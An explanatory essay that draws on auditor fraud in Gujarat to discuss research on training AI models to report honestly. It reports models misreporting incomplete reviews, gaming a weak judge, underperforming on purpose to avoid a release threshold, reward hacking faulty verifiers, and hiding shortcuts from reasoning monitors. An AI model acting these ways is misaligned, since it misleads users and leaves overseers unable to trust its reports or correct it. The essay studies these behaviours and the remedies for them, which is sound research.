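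The false readings also looked plausible. For particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), auditors under the old system reported 73% of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the repeat checks found only 19% in that range. Some auditors probably took no measurements at all. Plants paid auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

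Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one. Higher pay alone probably can't explain it either. Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper audits cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees, while the average fee rose by only 21,000, so an auditor who took the higher fee and still invented the readings would have made more money. The repeat checks made that risky, because an auditor who falsified readings at ten plants had about an 89% chance that the colleges would check at least one.

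Pollution also fell at the plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties from the regulator. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Part of the average effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and the effect falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped. Still, a fall in pollution is what one would expect if plants clean up when they can no longer buy a good report.

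The experiment introduced all the changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The changes also depend on each other. Repeat checks would be less effective if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor, as would random assignment if the fee didn't cover the measurements.

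### Judging the method or the result

The bonus in Gujarat depended on auditors' results. An assessor can also hold people accountable for their process by asking them to explain how they reached a conclusion. In a 1999 review of the research, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves judgment only under fairly specific conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically if they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain their reasoning. If they learn this only after committing themselves, they tend to defend what they have already decided. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has not revealed its own view, since people tend to agree with the audience when they know what it thinks.

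A signed form usually doesn't meet these conditions, because its reader often knows little about the work, asks no questions and plainly prefers to see every box ticked. A surprise conversation with an engineer about how they assessed a hazard comes much closer to meeting them.

Judging results can work better when the results are known. In a forecasting tournament that Tetlock and others described in 2017, people accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than people accountable for their method, though those accountable for method shared more useful knowledge. A forecast can be checked on a set date, but fire alarms and file reviews usually have no such date, so an assessor has to find the right answer by repeating some of the work, as the engineering colleges did.

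### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

Developers can train AI models to admit failure by giving them tasks that nobody could complete and rewarding honest admissions. Any claim of success on such a task is false, so the grader can detect false claims with certainty without reading the transcript. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI used this method in response to o3's false claims about its own actions.

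The GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI had introduced this training, yet they did badly on OverclaimBench. They left 219 reviews incomplete, admitted the gap in 14 of them, and misled the reader in the other 93.6%. The other nine models together misled the reader in about 75% of their incomplete reviews.

Nobody tested the same models without this training, so it may still have helped. But the result suggests that honesty about impossible tasks does not automatically carry over to long ones. An agent that lacks a tool has a clear obstacle to report, but one that has skipped 30 of 200 files does not. Developers could address this by also training on long reviews, with a grader that compares the report with the list of files opened.

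### Separating the admission from the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes another approach, tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, it is prompted for a "confession", in which it lists everything the answer should have done, assesses whether the answer did each thing, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore admit it without losing reward.

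An honest confession still has to score better than a false one. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a hard programming problem to show why they expect it to. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Faking is then the better strategy for the answer. Even if a false denial also fools the confession grader half the time, an honest confession scores better on average if the grader accepts it more than half the time. This is likely because the model can point to the line where it cheated.

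OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to signal rigor by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the failures in the answers. But the confessions, graded by the same judge, became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

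Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all answers, so it doesn't show what share of violations went unconfessed. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of answers, 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess about one violation in five.

OpenAI reports that most missed confessions came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. This limits how well confessions can expose useless checks, since a model won't confess to a check it believes was adequate. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may answer questions honestly but not volunteer anything else. In one of their tests, where scoring above a threshold would supposedly prevent the model's release, confessions seemed to get worse after training.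 The model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

Under confession training, the model keeps the reward for its fake solution, and a user who reads only the answer will still be misled. Developers could show the confession to users or use it to find and repair a faulty grader. If they used it to reduce the reward for the answer, admitting a violation would again lower the model's total reward, removing much of the incentive for honesty.

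### Changing the rubric during training

Other remedies try to stop a display from earning a reward. Rubrics for AI training often repeat general criteria such as "well-organized", which a model can satisfy by opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly removed part of each rubric, usually 30% or 50% of the criteria, at every training step. They scored all answers to a given question on the same remaining criteria so that the comparison was fair.

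They trained small models on medical and science questions with a weaker judge, and used a stronger judge to measure the models' real progress on other questions. Without dropout, both judges' scores rose at first, then the stronger judge's fell while the weaker judge's kept rising. The figures below are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model.

| Questions and training | Best score | Average late in training |
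|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Stopping the science run at its best point would have given a score of 67.5, compared with 57.4 with dropout. But a developer needs the stronger judge to know when to stop, and that judge costs about 20 times as much as the cheap one, while dropout adds no cost.

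Dropout also doesn't make honesty more rewarding in the sense of the inequality. On average, it doesn't change how a real answer ranks against an empty one, because it is as likely to remove a criterion the real answer meets as one the empty answer appears to meet. But it makes the reward less predictable for answers that depend on a single criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition about why the method works, not as an established mechanism.

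Randomly dropping criteria has less effect when a rubric repeats them. If a rubric states the same requirement three times and each copy is dropped half the time, all three disappear only one time in eight. A variant called block dropout groups similar criteria and drops each group as a whole, so the requirement disappears half the time. Block dropout further improved the stronger judge's score.

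### Auditing the reward check

An automatic check that accepts some wrong answers creates a similar problem. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how training with such a check can make a model worse. If the check accepts a share p of the model's answers and a share q of those are wrong, the share of correct answers is

p × (1 − q).

Suppose p rises from 60% to 80% during training while q rises from 10% to 40%. The reward goes up by a third, but correct answers fall from 54% to 48%.

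Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone can't show whether programs that pass the tests are correct. Two coding tasks can have the same tests even though every passing program is correct in one and some passing programs fail on untested inputs in the other. Training produces the same programs, passes and rewards for both tasks, so a monitor that sees only this record can't tell them apart. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones.

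The proof covers monitors with no other knowledge of what a correct answer looks like. The AI agent that found hidden shortcuts in CHERRL's training logs could recognise that praising one's own answer has nothing to do with health advice, so its success doesn't contradict the proof. Similarly, someone who knows the subject can read a program and see that it would fail.

An audit supplies the missing information by establishing whether a sample of accepted answers is correct. The training method then uses the results to make accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely. Moya and colleagues show that this works if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward that the faulty check still gives for errors. In their experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell, and auditing some of the answers reversed the fall. The theory assumes that the check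 never rejects a correct answer, but real tests sometimes do.

Like the repeat readings in Gujarat, the audit examines work that has already passed, which is where the damaging errors are.

### A penalty that taught concealment

A penalty meant for a behaviour can instead punish admitting to it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report on the model. The run was small and was not part of any released model.

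| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that go with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Shortcuts taken without any mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% of all shortcuts |

A developer who searched the reasoning for words such as "hack" would have concluded that the problem was going away. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, though it rests on only two runs.

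If the 26% rise in the features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, the published figures allow a rough estimate of how the number of shortcuts changed. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned 89 and left out 11. By the end there would have been 126, with about 80 mentioned and 46 left out. The number left out would have roughly quadrupled, while the number mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Most of the 61% drop in wording would have come from shorter descriptions of the shortcuts the model still mentioned.

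Google gives this episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In the inequality, the penalty lowered A, the reward for admission, and also d, because the reasoning was one way to detect a shortcut. Workers at the company Provan studied similarly reported only the incidents they couldn't hide. A developer can still read the reasoning to find a faulty test and then repair it.

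### What the remedies cost

Checking costs money. The new system in Gujarat paid auditors nearly twice the usual fee, and the repeat checks added to the cost. Some of the extra money paid for measurements that auditors had skipped under the old system. An AI developer faces the same choice between a cheap grader that reads only the final report and an expensive one that reads the transcript. Checking a random sample keeps the cost down, but the penalty or the reward for admission then has to be larger to make up for the lower chance of detection.

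Rewarding agents for admitting gaps can also produce too many admissions. If a grader gives credit for every stated doubt, an agent can add the same warning to every report, and readers can't use it to tell complete work from incomplete work. OpenAI now tests its models for "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which it lists among the deceptive behaviours it had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The remedy is to verify admissions as well as claims of success. An agent should earn credit for reporting that it skipped 30 files only if the log shows that it did.

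A model's report on its own weaknesses can also become a display of honesty. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tested what happens when an AI auditor reads such a report before trying to make the model misbehave. The researchers had trained some of the models to describe themselves better. The auditor relied more on the reports from the trained Llama and GPT-OSS models, even when those reports had become less accurate. It used the trained Qwen3's reports less often, although they matched the model's real weaknesses more closely. Training can therefore make a self-report more persuasive without making it more accurate, and a developer who measures only how much auditors use the reports would pick a model that describes itself less accurately.
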